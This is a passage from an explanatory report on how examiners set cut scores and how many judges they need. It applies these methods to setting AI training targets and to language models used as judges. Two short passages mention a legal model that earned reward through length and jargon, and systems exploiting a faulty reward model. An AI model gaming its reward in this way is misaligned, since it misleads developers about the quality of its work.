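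To turn a marker into a score, examiners use a model that relates success to ability. The simplest is the Rasch model, which puts a person's ability θ and a task's difficulty b on the same scale and gives the chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Solving for the ability that gives a chance of p yields

θ = b + ln(p / (1 − p))

The last term is 0 at 50%, about 0.71 at 67% and about 1.39 at 80%. Suppose five tasks have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the panel decides that the middle one is the hardest task the borderline candidate is likely to do. The table gives the results for three definitions of "likely". The expected score is the sum of the five chances of success.

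| "Likely" means at least | Ability at the cut | Expected score | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.5 of 5 | 50% |
| 67% | 0.71 | 3.1 of 5 | 62% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.6 of 5 | 73% |

The same marker gives cuts 23 points apart. In theory this shouldn't happen, because judges who are told to use 80% instead of 50% should move their markers to an easier task. But a judge who just thinks "yes, they could probably do that one" will leave the marker where it is. Cizek and colleagues still considered it an open question whether judges can apply any particular value consistently. Lin's *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* (2006) lists both the choice of value and judges' understanding of it as unresolved. The 67% value is mostly a convention, and some researchers prefer 50% with the Rasch model because ability and difficulty then coincide. For the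 National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005), which set performance levels for adults, the committee did not settle on 67% for all judges until the second session.

The Bookmark method is fast and works with a mixture of multiple-choice and open questions. A developer with a thousand tasks might prefer it to collecting a thousand probabilities from each judge. But someone must still order the tasks by how difficult they are for people, which requires results from many people on every task, and AI benchmarks rarely have these. A model's own success rates are a poor substitute, since models fail at some things that people find easy. The language-model estimates of human difficulty that Romero and colleagues tested could in principle be used instead, but their errors on some tests were large enough to scramble the order.

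### Judging real work instead of imagined people

People are used to deciding whether a colleague or a piece of work is good enough, and Zieky and Perie think this familiarity leads to better judgements than guessing how an imaginary candidate would answer. Two methods use this familiar kind of judgement.

In the borderline-group method, judges name real test-takers whose skill is on the line between passing and failing, and the cut score is the group's median score. If nine borderline paralegals score 52, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 66, 70 and 91, the median is 63. The average would be 65 because it is pulled up by the paralegal who scored 91, who probably wasn't borderline. Widely spread scores suggest that the judges disagree about what "borderline" means or have put people they don't know well in the group. The method is simple, but there may be few clear borderline cases.

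To set a training target, judges could pick examples of any level. A developer who wants ordinary competent work could ask a panel to choose fifty contract reviews of that standard. The developer would then score the reviews with the reward model and use the median score as the target. This would add a panel's judgement of quality to the demonstration-matching method of Rita and colleagues.

In the contrasting-groups method, judges sort test-takers into qualified and unqualified without seeing their scores. Examiners then work out what share of people at each score the judges called qualified. This share normally rises with the score, and the usual cut is the point where it reaches 50%. Small samples give a jagged line, so examiners smooth it, often with logistic regression, which fits the curve

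ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bs

where p is the share of qualified people at score s, and a and b are numbers estimated from the data.

The 50% point assumes that passing an unqualified person is exactly as bad as failing a qualified one. If it is L times as bad, passing everyone at a given score does harm in proportion to L(1 − p), and failing them all does harm in proportion to p. The best cut is where the two are equal, which is at

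p = L / (1 + L)

If L is 2, the cut belongs at the score where 67% are qualified, and if L is 3, where 75% are. On the fitted curve, this raises the cut by ln(L)/b. If b is 0.2 per point, an L of 2 raises the cut by about 3.5 points and an L of 3 by about 5.5.

The usual 50% point makes a poor training target. If judges sort pieces of work instead of people, half of the work at that score is not good enough, so a system trained to that level would presumably disappoint its users half the time. A developer might prefer the score at which judges accept 90% of the work, which corresponds to an L of 9 and, with the same curve, a target 11 points higher.

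### Sorting work that has no answer key

The contrasting groups method can work for essays, reports and computer code. In a version called the Body of Work method, judges read everything a candidate wrote and assign it to a level. Zieky and Perie describe doing this in stages to save effort. Judges first sort about 30 sets of work that cover the whole range of scores. Suppose they all place work below 46 points in the lower level and work from 61 to 71 in the higher one, but disagree about work from 46 to 60. The cut then lies in that range, so the judges next sort another 20 or 30 sets from that range only.

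The method also works when scores from different places mean different things. *Applying a Contrasting Groups Standard Setting Methodology* (Evans, 2023) describes a school assessment programme in New Hampshire that covered up to 13 districts and around 10,000 students. Each district had its own classroom tests and grading scale. The programme did not collect results for single questions, and students in each grade had only one task in common, which ruled out methods like Angoff's. Instead, teachers matched each student to one of four written descriptions of achievement, and the programme used logistic regression to find the score at which a student had a 50% chance of being at a given level or above. It repeated this every year for each district, subject and grade.

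Reward models present a similar problem, because each has its own scale. To set a target on that scale, a developer could collect a few hundred human-written contract reviews and have a panel sort them into adequate and inadequate. The developer would then run the reward model on the same reviews, fit the curve, and find the reward at which the panel accepted 90% of reviews. Zieky and Perie suggest aiming for at least 100 examples in each category. Choosing examples spread evenly over the range of scores where the cut might fall makes better use of the judges' time than choosing them at random.

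The main danger is that the curve is fitted to human work. A model in training may earn the same reward by other means, as Sahoo and Shenk's legal model did with length and jargon, and its work may then be much worse than human work with that reward. During training, the panel would therefore have to sort some of the model's output too, and the developer would have to refit the curve, much as New Hampshire did every year.

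### Limits on who may fail

A panel can agree on a standard and still set a pass mark that almost nobody reaches. The Hofstee method prevents this by asking each judge for the lowest and highest acceptable pass marks and the lowest and highest acceptable failure rates. Organisers average the answers and, on a graph of failure rate against pass mark, draw a line from the lowest mark and highest failure rate to the highest mark and lowest failure rate. They then plot the share of candidates who would fail at each possible mark, and the pass mark is where this curve crosses the line.

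In the Korean study, the judges' average limits before the Angoff rounds were 61.4% to 70.4% for the pass mark and 3.43% to 11.3% for the failure rate. The curve crossed the line at a mark of 65.0%, which 7.9% of candidates failed to reach. The judges were more lenient when they answered again after two Angoff rounds, and the pass mark fell to 63.8%.

The method gives no answer if the line and the curve don't meet. This would have happened if a quarter of the Korean candidates had scored below 61.4%, because every mark the judges were willing to accept would have failed more people than they could tolerate. A related method by Beuk starts from the pass mark and pass rate that judges expect. If the results don't fit both, it adjusts both, changing more the one the judges disagree about more.

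For an AI target, the failure rate would be that of the people in the reference group, since the system being trained has none in this sense. A panel could decide that a target for tenancy reviews should be between 60% and 75%, and that between 20% and 50% of practising paralegals should fall below it. This bases the target on both the work and what real paralegals can do, but it requires scores from a representative group of them. Each judge gives only four numbers, which contain very little information about the tasks, so the Hofstee method seems better for checking a target than for setting one. Some examiners already use it this way, as a fallback when an Angoff cut fails its reality check.

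### A cut from the best scores

Cohen-Schotanus and van der Vleuten (2010), in *A standard setting method with the best performing students*, wanted a method that needed no panel, so they looked at old results from two Dutch universities. Maastricht had set its pass marks relative to other students' scores, which kept the failure rate near 17% but let the required score vary between 15% and 46% from test to test. Groningen had required a fixed 60%, and between 17% and 97% of students had failed. Their compromise, usually called the Cohen method, reduced both kinds of variation. It uses the strongest students' scores to judge how hard the test was, since a test on which even they do badly was probably too hard.

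Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, a comparison of faculty and language-model judges, also calculated a Cohen cut, using the formula

cut = cN + 0.60(N* − cN)

The cut is 60% of the way from the score expected from pure guessing to the score of a very strong student, taken as the 95th percentile. On a test of 120 four-option questions, guessing gives 30 points on average. If the 95th-percentile score is 114, the cut is 30 + 0.60 × 84, or 80.4 points (67%). If that score is 120, the cut is 84 points (70%).

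Every extra point at the top therefore raises the cut by 0.6 points, even if everyone else's score stays the same. A developer who tests people with AI assistants, or recruits a few exceptional experts, will get a higher target for that reason alone. With only ten people, the 95th percentile is hardly different from the best score. The method is also uninformative when the strongest people get everything right, because the cut then depends only on the guessing rate. For open questions that nobody can guess, it is then always 60%. That 60% is a convention and does not show that work at that level is good enough.

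### Choosing a method

For exams, Zieky and Perie recommend the contrasting-groups method whenever qualified judges can see the candidates' work, because no other method can estimate how often each type of wrong decision will occur. Their second choice is the borderline-group method. They would use methods based on imagined candidates when neither is possible, or when the standard should reflect the views of people who can't observe candidates, such as employers. The same order seems sensible for AI training, because much of the work developers want from AI systems is open-ended.

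| Method | What it needs | Main weakness | When to use it for a training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff | Tasks with a clear scoring rule, and judges who know how people do on them | Judges struggle to picture the borderline candidate | Familiar work tasks that few people have been tested on |
| Bookmark | Tasks in order of difficulty, based on many people's results | The cut moves with the chosen chance of success | Large sets of tasks that already have good human data |
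| Borderline group | Scores for people or work that judges place at the chosen level | Clear examples may be scarce | When judges can pick out examples of the level wanted |
| Contrasting groups | A few hundred scored examples for judges to sort | The link between score and quality may not hold for the system's own output | Open-ended work, and targets on a reward model's scale |
| Hofstee | Four limits from each judge, and scores from a representative group | May give no answer, and uses little information about the tasks | As a check on a target from another method |
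| Cohen | Scores from a large group, without judges | Follows the strongest performers | As a rough first figure when no panel is available |

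## How much judges disagree and how many are needed

A cut score set by judges depends on who the judges are. In a study by Kassab and colleagues, ten teachers at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates used a modified Angoff method on a second-year exam with 120 multiple-choice questions. They had two hours of training, received the correct answers and the students' past grades, and made their estimates without discussing the questions. The most lenient judge's estimates gave a cut score of 59.2%, the strictest judge's gave 81.2%, and the average across all ten judges was 69.1%.

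If a developer had asked only one of these ten teachers for a performance target, the number could have differed by up to 22 points depending on which teacher they asked. The average of all ten is steadier, but another ten teachers would still have produced a slightly different average. The size of that difference depends on how the teachers disagree, because only some kinds of disagreement cancel out over a long test.

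### Harshness, difficulty and interaction

Statisticians split the variation in a panel's estimates into three parts. Harshness is a judge's tendency to give higher estimates than colleagues on every question, which raises the cut score. Difficulty is the variation between questions, which should be large in a good panel's estimates because borderline candidates do better on easy questions than on hard ones. Interaction is the remaining variation. For example, a pharmacologist might be strict about drug doses but lenient about genetics.

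The three paralegals who rated the tenancy tasks gave an average estimate of 64%. Judge B, one of the three, averaged 56%, which is 8 points more lenient than the panel. For the task of spotting two conflicting clauses, the panel's average was 68%, so if only the judge's harshness and the task's difficulty mattered, Judge B would have estimated about 60%. Judge B estimated 70%, and the 10-point difference is interaction. When judges rate each task only once, interaction also includes random error, such as misreading a question.

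The table gives the three parts for the medical school's panel. Each part is a variance, which is an average squared distance, so the units are squared percentage points.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Harshness of the judges | 52.64 | 16% |
| Difficulty of the questions | 58.94 | 18% |
| Interaction | 209.50 | 65% |

Interaction is by far the largest part of the disagreement, but it has little effect on the cut score. A judge who is too strict on one question will probably be too lenient on another, and over 120 questions these errors nearly cancel. Harshness pushes all of a judge's estimates in the same direction, so only adding more judges reduces its effect.

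### The standard error of the cut score

The standard error of the cut score is how much the cut would be expected to vary if other judges had taken part. The formula is

standard error = √(judge variance / judges + interaction variance / (items × judges))

For the medical school, the harshness term is 52.64/10, or 5.26, and the interaction term is 209.50/(120 × 10), or 0.17. Their sum is 5.44, and its square root is 2.33 points. If the ten judges were a random sample from a large pool of similar teachers, about 95% of such panels would set a cut within 4.6 points of the pool's average.

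A shortcut uses only each judge's cut score. The ten cut scores have a standard deviation of about 7.4 points, and dividing that by √10 also gives 2.33. The two methods agree because a judge's cut score already includes that judge's harshness and whatever interaction is left after averaging over the questions. For the three paralegals, whose cut scores were 62%, 56% and 74%, the shortcut gives their average a standard error of 5.3 points, though this estimate is very uncertain with so few judges.

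If judges at the medical school always varied this much, panels of other sizes would have these standard errors:

| Judges | Standard error (points) | 95% of panels fall within |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.69 | 7.2 points |
| 10 | 2.33 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 1.65 | 3.2 points |
| 40 | 1.17 | 2.3 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many judges. Adding questions hardly helps. With ten judges, doubling the test to 240 questions would reduce the standard error only from 2.33 to 2.31.

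Using more judges could reduce the standard error without requiring more estimates. Ten judges who each rate 120 questions make 1,200 estimates. Forty judges could make the same number if each rated 30 questions and ten judges rated each question. Differences in harshness would then average out over forty people instead of ten, and the standard error would fall to about 1.22, close to what forty judges would achieve by rating every question. This would require training thirty more people.

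Studies of cut scores often report a reliability coefficient, which can mislead a developer who wants to know how stable the cut is. Kassab and colleagues give a "G coefficient" of 0.738 for their ten judges. It equals the difficulty variance divided by the sum of the difficulty variance and a tenth of the interaction variance, so it measures how consistently the panel ranks the questions. It does not include differences in the judges' harshness, so it would have been the same if their cut scores had been spread over 40 points instead of 22.

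### How many judges are enough

The number of judges needed depends on how much error the developer can accept. With the spread found at the medical school, 9 judges are enough to be 95% confident that the error is below 5 points, but getting it below 2 points requires 53 judges, and keeping it within one question out of 120 requires about 300. Jaeger estimated in 1991 that keeping the error within one question requires at least 87 judges drawn at random from a large pool. Most published recommendations are much lower, between 5 and 30 judges.

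Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, simulated 4,900 panels of 5 to 80 judges, with each panel rating 5 to 80 questions. Each judge had a level of harshness and accuracy, and some influence over the others. Because the researchers had fixed the correct cut score in advance, they could measure how far each panel missed it, which nobody can do with a real panel.

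Precision kept improving up to about 30 judges on tests of ten or fewer questions, but improved little beyond 15 to 20 judges on longer tests. Shulruf and colleagues recommend about 15 judges for a test of 80 or more questions, at least 20 for one of about 15 questions, and about 30 for one of ten. The advice for short tests matters to AI developers because an evaluation built from long work assignments may contain only a few tasks.

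In the simulation, a second round in which judges influenced each other did not make the cuts more accurate. But the simulated judges saw no exam results between rounds, while the Korean specialists saw pass rates and changed their cut. New information about candidates may therefore be a better reason for a second round than discussion.

The simulation's results are optimistic because it drew judges' strictness from a distribution centred on the correct answer, so a large enough panel was bound to come close. If every available judge is too strict, perhaps because they all teach the subject, even a panel of a hundred will set the pass mark too high. Shulruf and colleagues also recommend mixing experts with non-experts, but this partly follows from their assumption, taken from earlier studies, that experts are stricter.

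Even in this favourable setting, how closely a panel's judges agreed explained only 5.1% of the variation in how far panels were from the correct cut. A developer therefore shouldn't trust a target just because the judges gave similar numbers.

### Moving the number to allow for error

The standard error of the cut score describes uncertainty about the standard. Uncertainty about a candidate's score is a separate matter, because someone who took an equivalent test the next day would probably score a little differently. Examiners estimate this second error, the standard error of measurement, as

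standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r)

where SD is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores and r is the reliability of the exam. At the medical school, SD was 15.0 points and r was 0.91, so the error was 15.0 × √0.09, or 4.5 points. More judges would not reduce it, but a longer or more reliable exam would.

To be fair to candidates, Kassab and colleagues subtracted this error from the panel's cut, which lowered the pass mark from 69.1% to 64.7%. A student whose true level is exactly 69.1% would fail about half the time by chance under the unadjusted mark, but passes about 84% of the time under the lower one. The drawback is that a student whose true level is 64.7%, below the panel's standard, now passes half the time instead of 16% of the time. Examiners who lower the mark are deciding that failing a competent student is a worse mistake than passing one who falls short. For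 airline pilots, they might decide the opposite and raise the mark.

Such an adjustment can easily distort results, as the study's comparison with the Cohen method shows. The published Cohen cut is 68.2%, supposedly after the same subtraction. But the Cohen formula cannot give more than 70% on this exam, so the adjusted cut could be at most 65.5%. Apparently nobody subtracted the error. This omission may entirely explain why the Cohen method failed more students than the faculty's Angoff cut, 36% against 29%.

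Exam research offers no rule for adjusting a level that a system should reach but not exceed, though the same reasoning can supply one. Suppose each point above the right level does L times as much harm as each point below it. The expected harm is then lowest if the developer sets the target where the chance that the right level lies below it is

1 / (1 + L)

If both errors are equally bad, L is 1, the chance of overshooting should be 50%, and the panel's average needs no adjustment. If overshooting is four times as bad, the chance should be 20%. With a cut of 69.1 and a standard error of 2.33, and assuming panels' errors are normally distributed, this gives a target of about 67.2. If undershooting is four times as bad, the target is 71.1.

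A developer who worries that a system will exploit a faulty reward model would therefore lower the target, while one building a medical assistant might raise it, because worse advice can hurt patients. A developer who copies the examiners' habit of subtracting one standard error is assuming that setting the target too high is about five times as bad as setting it too low, and should make that assumption only deliberately.

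This calculation should use the standard error of the cut score, because the uncertainty is about where to set the target. The standard error of measurement matters when the developer tests the trained system and uses its score to decide whether it has exceeded the target. The figure of 4.5 points came from students, so a developer would have to test the system repeatedly to estimate its own error.

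### When judges disagree for a reason

Judges often estimate different things, but the formula treats them as estimating the same thing with more or less error. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* warns that assessors may have very different ideas of the borderline candidate, and that specialists may not know what students at a given stage should have learned.

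Part of the problem is the anchor statement, which tells judges whom to imagine. Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017) found in *Angoff anchor statements* that judges in published studies are variously asked to imagine a minimally "acceptable", "competent", "proficient" or "qualified" candidate. Their own medical school had asked judges to imagine a hundred minimally competent graduates, while a British group of medical schools asked about "just safe" first-year doctors. A just-safe doctor and a just-passing student could be quite different. Some definitions are also circular, describing the borderline candidate as someone who barely meets the standard the judges are supposed to set.

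The review also distinguishes what a candidate would get right from what every candidate should get right. A judge picturing weak students may expect only half of them to know the dose at which a common drug becomes dangerous, while a judge thinking about patients may want every student to know it. Averaging 50% and 100% gives 75%, which is neither an estimate of how many weak students would know the dose nor a standard for how many should.

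*Standard setting anchor statements* (Burr, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alternative based on what students should know. Judges gave each question a score from 1 to 3 for how much other knowledge depends on it, how often students will need it, and how serious a mistake would be. Fifteen judges, in groups of seven and eight, rated the same two 100-question tests with both methods. The groups used the methods in different orders so that familiarity with the questions would not favour either method.

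The judges' average cut was 40.5% with the Angoff method and 53.0% with the importance ratings. The two methods' ratings of individual questions were not significantly correlated, so harder questions were not consistently rated as more or less important. The importance ratings also widened the gap between the groups' cuts. On the second test, the groups were 1 point apart with the Angoff method and almost 15 points apart with the importance ratings.

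The trial is limited evidence about wording because it changed the rating scale together with the instruction, so their effects can't be separated. On a three-point scale whose ends stand for 0% and 100%, a judge who always picked the middle option would produce a cut score of 50%, and the actual result was close to that. All 15 judges were also co-authors of the study. The trial does show that the same people can give answers more than 12 points apart when asked a different question, a gap several times the standard error of a typical panel.

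A developer should therefore write the judges' instruction to suit the target's purpose. Judges setting a target for simulated pupils should estimate what pupils would do. For a system that checks prescriptions, it may be better to ask judges which errors a pharmacist should catch, but they will then need some idea of what pharmacists actually catch, or they will ask for perfection.

Judges can also read the scoring rule differently. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners grade 15 essay answers for a mock Thai bar exam. The official rule combines the correctness of the conclusion with the quality of the reasoning. A correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good.

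One candidate reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that decided the case. The three examiners scored this answer 1, 7 and 8, though they all agreed that the conclusion was correct. The rule doesn't cover a missing citation of this kind, so one examiner treated the reasoning as unusable and the other two as good. The same thing happened with two other answers to that question.

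These three answers account for most of the examiners' disagreement. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.36 for all 15 answers and 0.73 without the three. The pattern in the scores is clear, but the estimate for the full set is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.71.

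Adding examiners wouldn't solve this. If a third of all examiners hold the strict view, a panel of 300 will give the first answer an average of about 5.3, with a small standard error, although hardly any of them think 5.3 is the right score. Someone has to decide whether the citation is essential and write that into the rule. Before averaging, a developer should plot the judges' cut scores and read their reasons. Two separate clusters suggest that the judges answered different questions, and the developer can then choose one standard instead of training toward a midpoint.

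### Language models as judges

Language models could make large panels much cheaper. Kassab and colleagues gave five models the same exam, answers, grades and training slides as the teachers and told each to act as a faculty expert. The models' cut scores ranged from 66.2% to 72.2%. Their average was 68.9%, 0.2 points below the teachers' average, and its standard error was 1.28 points with half as many models as teachers. The models' estimates also correlated slightly better than the teachers' with how many students answered each question correctly (0.55 against 0.44). However, Kassab and colleagues did not test whether that difference could be due to chance, and the student results came from all the students rather than just the borderline ones.

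The paper reports that the two panels' cuts passed the same 52 of 73 students. This match follows from the similar averages, so it is not separate evidence that the panels agree. After the adjustment for measurement error, both cuts lay between 77 and 78 correct answers out of 120, so no student could have passed one and failed the other. The averages are close partly by luck. If both panels are samples of possible judges, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2.33² + 1.28²), or 2.7 points, so the results are compatible with a real gap of about 5 points in either direction.

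The smaller standard error would be evidence that the models were more accurate only if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, because developers train models on much of the same text and with similar methods. If every model overestimated borderline students by six points, all five cut scores would rise by the same amount and the standard error would still be 1.28.

When any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n judges is worth only

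n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent judges, and no number of models is worth more than two. The spread between the models would also understate their typical error, because it leaves out the part they share. Allowing for both effects, the true standard error would be about 3.1 points instead of 1.28. Nobody has measured ρ for this task, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

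Kassab and colleagues acknowledge that similar training may explain the agreement. They also note that models and teachers saw the same past grades, which may have made their estimates more alike, and that each model ran only once. Teachers at one school share a curriculum and colleagues, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent either.

When asked to describe the borderline candidate, the models gave different answers. DeepSeek described students with grades near the pass threshold, Grok described typical mistakes, and MedGemma cited question difficulty as the basis for its estimates without describing a student. These explanations came after the estimates and may not reflect how the models produced them. Kato responded to the study in the same journal with *Interpreting the Minimally Competent Candidate in AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting* (2026), and Kassab and colleagues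 published a reply.

The study would be hard to repeat exactly because the paper is inconsistent about which models it tested. It calls OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 in some places and GPT-5.4 in others, and one table lists Med-PaLM 2 where the rest of the paper has MedGemma.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited 12 models that graded essays and found that they differed widely in harshness. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. Each model scored 977 Portuguese essays, written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 below, a range of 219 points. Yet all the models' scores correlated similarly with the human ones, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure harshness,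 so a developer who chose a model by correlation could easily pick one that is far too strict.

On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the averages of eleven models spanned 15 to 33% of it. Eleven raters will have a wider range than two, but the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the humans'.

The models in the medical study agreed much more closely. This may be partly because estimating how students will do is a different task from grading essays. The past grades may also have given those models a common starting point. If so, a developer who asks models to set a target without any data on human performance should expect more disagreement.

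Running a model repeatedly does not correct its harshness. Most of the 12 models gave consistent scores after a single run, but on three of the four English sets even the best model's scores were further from a human rater's than a second human's were. A new version can also shift the whole scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a developer who made this update might think the standard of work had dropped.

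Correcting a model's average error, measured against human scores on about 100 essays, makes the model more accurate but not accurate enough to use alone. Sunkavalli tried this with a strict, inexpensive model and a pass mark of 600. Before the correction, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on the model's. Afterwards the figure was 10%, but another 16% passed on the model's scores and failed on the human ones, so the model still got about one essay in four wrong. This test was not part of the pre-registered plan. For a performance target, it might be sensible to have models estimate which tasks are harder than others and have people set the overall level.

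Models may also miss legitimate minority views. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the Thai bar answers to 26 models, and none consistently agreed with the strict examiner on the three disputed answers. For 22 of the models, the average score on these answers was within the two lenient examiners' range or no more than a point below it. The three models studied most closely had an alpha of 0.77, about twice the human panel's. But removing the strict examiner raises the agreement between the other two to 0.76, so the models' agreement is higher almost entirely because they had no dissenter.

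This is thin evidence of a general tendency, because it comes from three disputed answers to one question and a single dissenting examiner. But it points to a more general problem with how developers select model judges. They usually pick the model that agrees best with a human panel, which favours models that side with the majority when the panel is split. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of language models in second-language testing, treats agreement with human raters as necessary but insufficient evidence that scores are valid. A developer who wants a strict reading of an unclear rule will have to write it into the instructions, because a panel of models is unlikely to reveal that anyone reads the rule that way.

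## Why the number changes with method, panel and year

The standard error of the cut score measures only how much the score would vary with different judges. A different method, a separate meeting or a new version of the test can change the cut score by much more. Researchers can detect these effects only by setting the same standard more than once.

### Several methods on one exam

George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting: Comparison of two methods*, set two pass marks for the same 50-question psychiatry exam. Seven psychiatrists using a modified Angoff method set a mark of 58%, which all 78 medical students reached. A norm-referenced mark, one standard deviation below the average, passed 66 of them, or 85%. (The paper reports 78% agreement between the methods, but the figure should be 85%, because the Angoff mark passed everyone and the methods therefore agreed on every student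 the other mark passed.) Failing the norm-referenced mark is weak evidence that the other 12 students knew too little, because in a normal distribution about 16% of people score at least that far below average, however good the whole group is.

Angoff is sometimes the stricter method. George and colleagues cite a study by Verhoeven and others in which 56.5% of students failed under the Angoff pass mark and 10.1% failed under the norm-referenced one.

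In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* (2018), Park, Ahn and colleagues had the same six professors apply four methods to 250 questions in one day. One was the Ebel method, in which judges sort questions by difficulty and importance and then estimate the borderline candidate's success rate for each group. The table shows how the 2,622 real candidates would have fared.

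| Method | Cut score | Candidates who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 71.3% | 37.0% |
| Bookmark | 64.5% | 22.6% |
| Ebel | 62.2% | 20.3% |
| Hofstee | 62.0% | 20.3% |

The choice between the Angoff and Ebel methods would have decided whether 438 people got a licence. For the Hofstee method, the professors' highest acceptable pass mark averaged 70%, so their own Angoff estimates produced a standard they considered too high. The three lower cuts are close to the exam's official pass mark of 60%, but the professors were national examiners and presumably had that figure in mind.

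Jaeger reviewed comparisons of this kind in 1989, covering 12 studies and 32 exams. On the median exam, the highest pass mark was about one and a half times the lowest, for example 75% against 50%. In *Performance Standards* (2003), Linn reports a broad consensus that different methods give different standards.

However, this doesn't show that some methods are stricter than others. Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos (1998), in *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures*, point out that Angoff could give the highest cut in one of Jaeger's comparisons and the lowest in the next. The ratio of highest to lowest also can't fall below 1, so even two panels using the same method would seem to disagree. Bontempo and colleagues therefore measured how far above or below Angoff each method's cut fell, in over 90 comparisons from ten studies. The average difference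 was almost zero, and cuts from the same method varied at least as much as cuts from different methods. With so few studies, they could easily have missed real differences, but their results don't give developers a standard number of points to subtract for using Angoff.

Nedelsky's method is a likely exception. Judges cross out the options that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong, and assume the candidate guesses among the rest. Shepard (1980), in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, explains that this allows only a few probabilities. The chance is 50% with two options left and 100% with one, so a judge who thinks it is 75% has to choose between them. Several studies found that the method gave lower cut scores than other methods. The committee for the American landscape architects' exam switched to it from Angoff's method to get a lower cut score, because state boards expected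 more people to pass.

The contrasting-groups method gives a different cut when the ratio of qualified to unqualified people in the sample changes, as *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods*, from the American testing organisation ETS, found in eight schools. When more of the sample is qualified, a larger share of the people at each score is qualified, so that share reaches 50% at a lower score. With the slope of 0.2 per point used earlier, a developer who collects four adequate contract reviews for every inadequate one will get a cut ln(4)/0.2, or about 7 points, below the cut from equal numbers. The developer can at least justify the ratio by taking reviews as they come from real offices.

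### Two panels, one method

Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025), in *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, divided 12 dental specialists at a Malaysian university into two panels of six. They matched the panels on gender, ethnicity, experience and rank, and both panels had nearly the same mix of specialties. Both had the same training and used a modified Angoff method on the same 20 multiple-choice questions, with a discussion before the final round. One panel's average pass mark was 49.3% and the other's was 65.8%.

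Neither panel showed any sign of a problem. The judges' final cuts had a standard deviation of 2.7 points in one panel and 1.9 in the other, so the usual shortcut gives each panel a standard error of about 1 point, yet the panels' results were 16.5 points apart. The shortcut assumes that judges work independently, but these judges had just reached agreement through discussion. Linn makes the same objection to final-round figures in general, and adds that whoever leads the meeting may influence the result. In Malaysia, a different person led each panel, so the gap could come from the leaders, the discussions or the judges.

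This may be close to the worst case, because the judges were all new to the task, there were few questions, and nobody saw how students had performed. On ten short-answer questions, the panels' cuts were only 4.7 points apart, which could be chance. Ho and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Tannenbaum and Kannan of nine teacher-licensing tests, in which pairs of panels, each with 14 to 23 judges, set nearly identical cuts. A developer's first panel will probably be more like the Malaysian ones, since it is likely to be small and inexperienced and to have little human data.

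### The dispute over America's national assessment

The longest argument about whether to trust a cut score concerns the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. It reports results for the country, states and large groups, so no child passes or fails. In 1990, its governing board decided to report how many students reached each of three levels, called Basic, Proficient and Advanced. These levels were supposed to describe what students should know, whereas NAEP had previously reported what they did know.

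Congress's auditors judged the board's first attempt "procedurally flawed" in GAO's *Educational Achievement Standards* (1993). For the 1992 tests, the board's contractor gathered panels of teachers, other educators and members of the public. The panelists used a version of the Angoff method in which they estimated three probabilities for each multiple-choice question, one for a student on the border of each level.

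A panel from the National Academy of Education, a society of education researchers, evaluated the results. Its report, *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement* (Shepard, Glaser and colleagues, 1993), described four field studies, each with more than 1,000 students, and concluded that the levels were unreasonably high. According to *Yet Another Report Assails NAEP Assessment Methods* (Viadero, 1993), the researchers compared NAEP's results with teachers' ratings, college admissions tests and other exams. In all but one case, the other evidence placed more students at each level than NAEP did. The researchers also doubted that judges could picture a borderline student, and found that judges differed from each other almost as much as students differed on the whole test.

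The cut also depended partly on the mix of questions in the test. Judges' estimates for written answers typically led to higher cuts than their estimates for multiple-choice questions, and easy questions gave different cuts from hard ones. If the judges had pictured the same student for every question, all the questions should have led to about the same cut on NAEP's scale.

The academy's panel recommended dropping the Angoff method and not reporting the 1992 results by level. Mark Musick, the board's chairman, and other defenders argued that Angoff was a common method, that the researchers had ignored data from Kentucky that matched NAEP's results, and that setting standards is a matter of policy and informed judgement. The board lowered the mathematics cut scores by one standard error, kept the reading cut scores and published both. In 1994, Congress made the levels provisional until an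 evaluation found them reasonable, valid and informative.

The 1996 science test went worse. The judges for 13-to-14-year-olds said they weren't confident that they agreed on what the levels meant. Hardly any students reached Advanced. Members of the board then compared the results with international tests and college-level exams and reset most of the cuts themselves, which moved as many as 40 of about 190 questions in a grade from one level to another. A group of science educators refused to write descriptions for the new levels because the questions no longer fitted the board's definitions. The board had started out setting cuts to match its descriptions, but it ended up publishing a second group's descriptions of what students at the new cuts could do.

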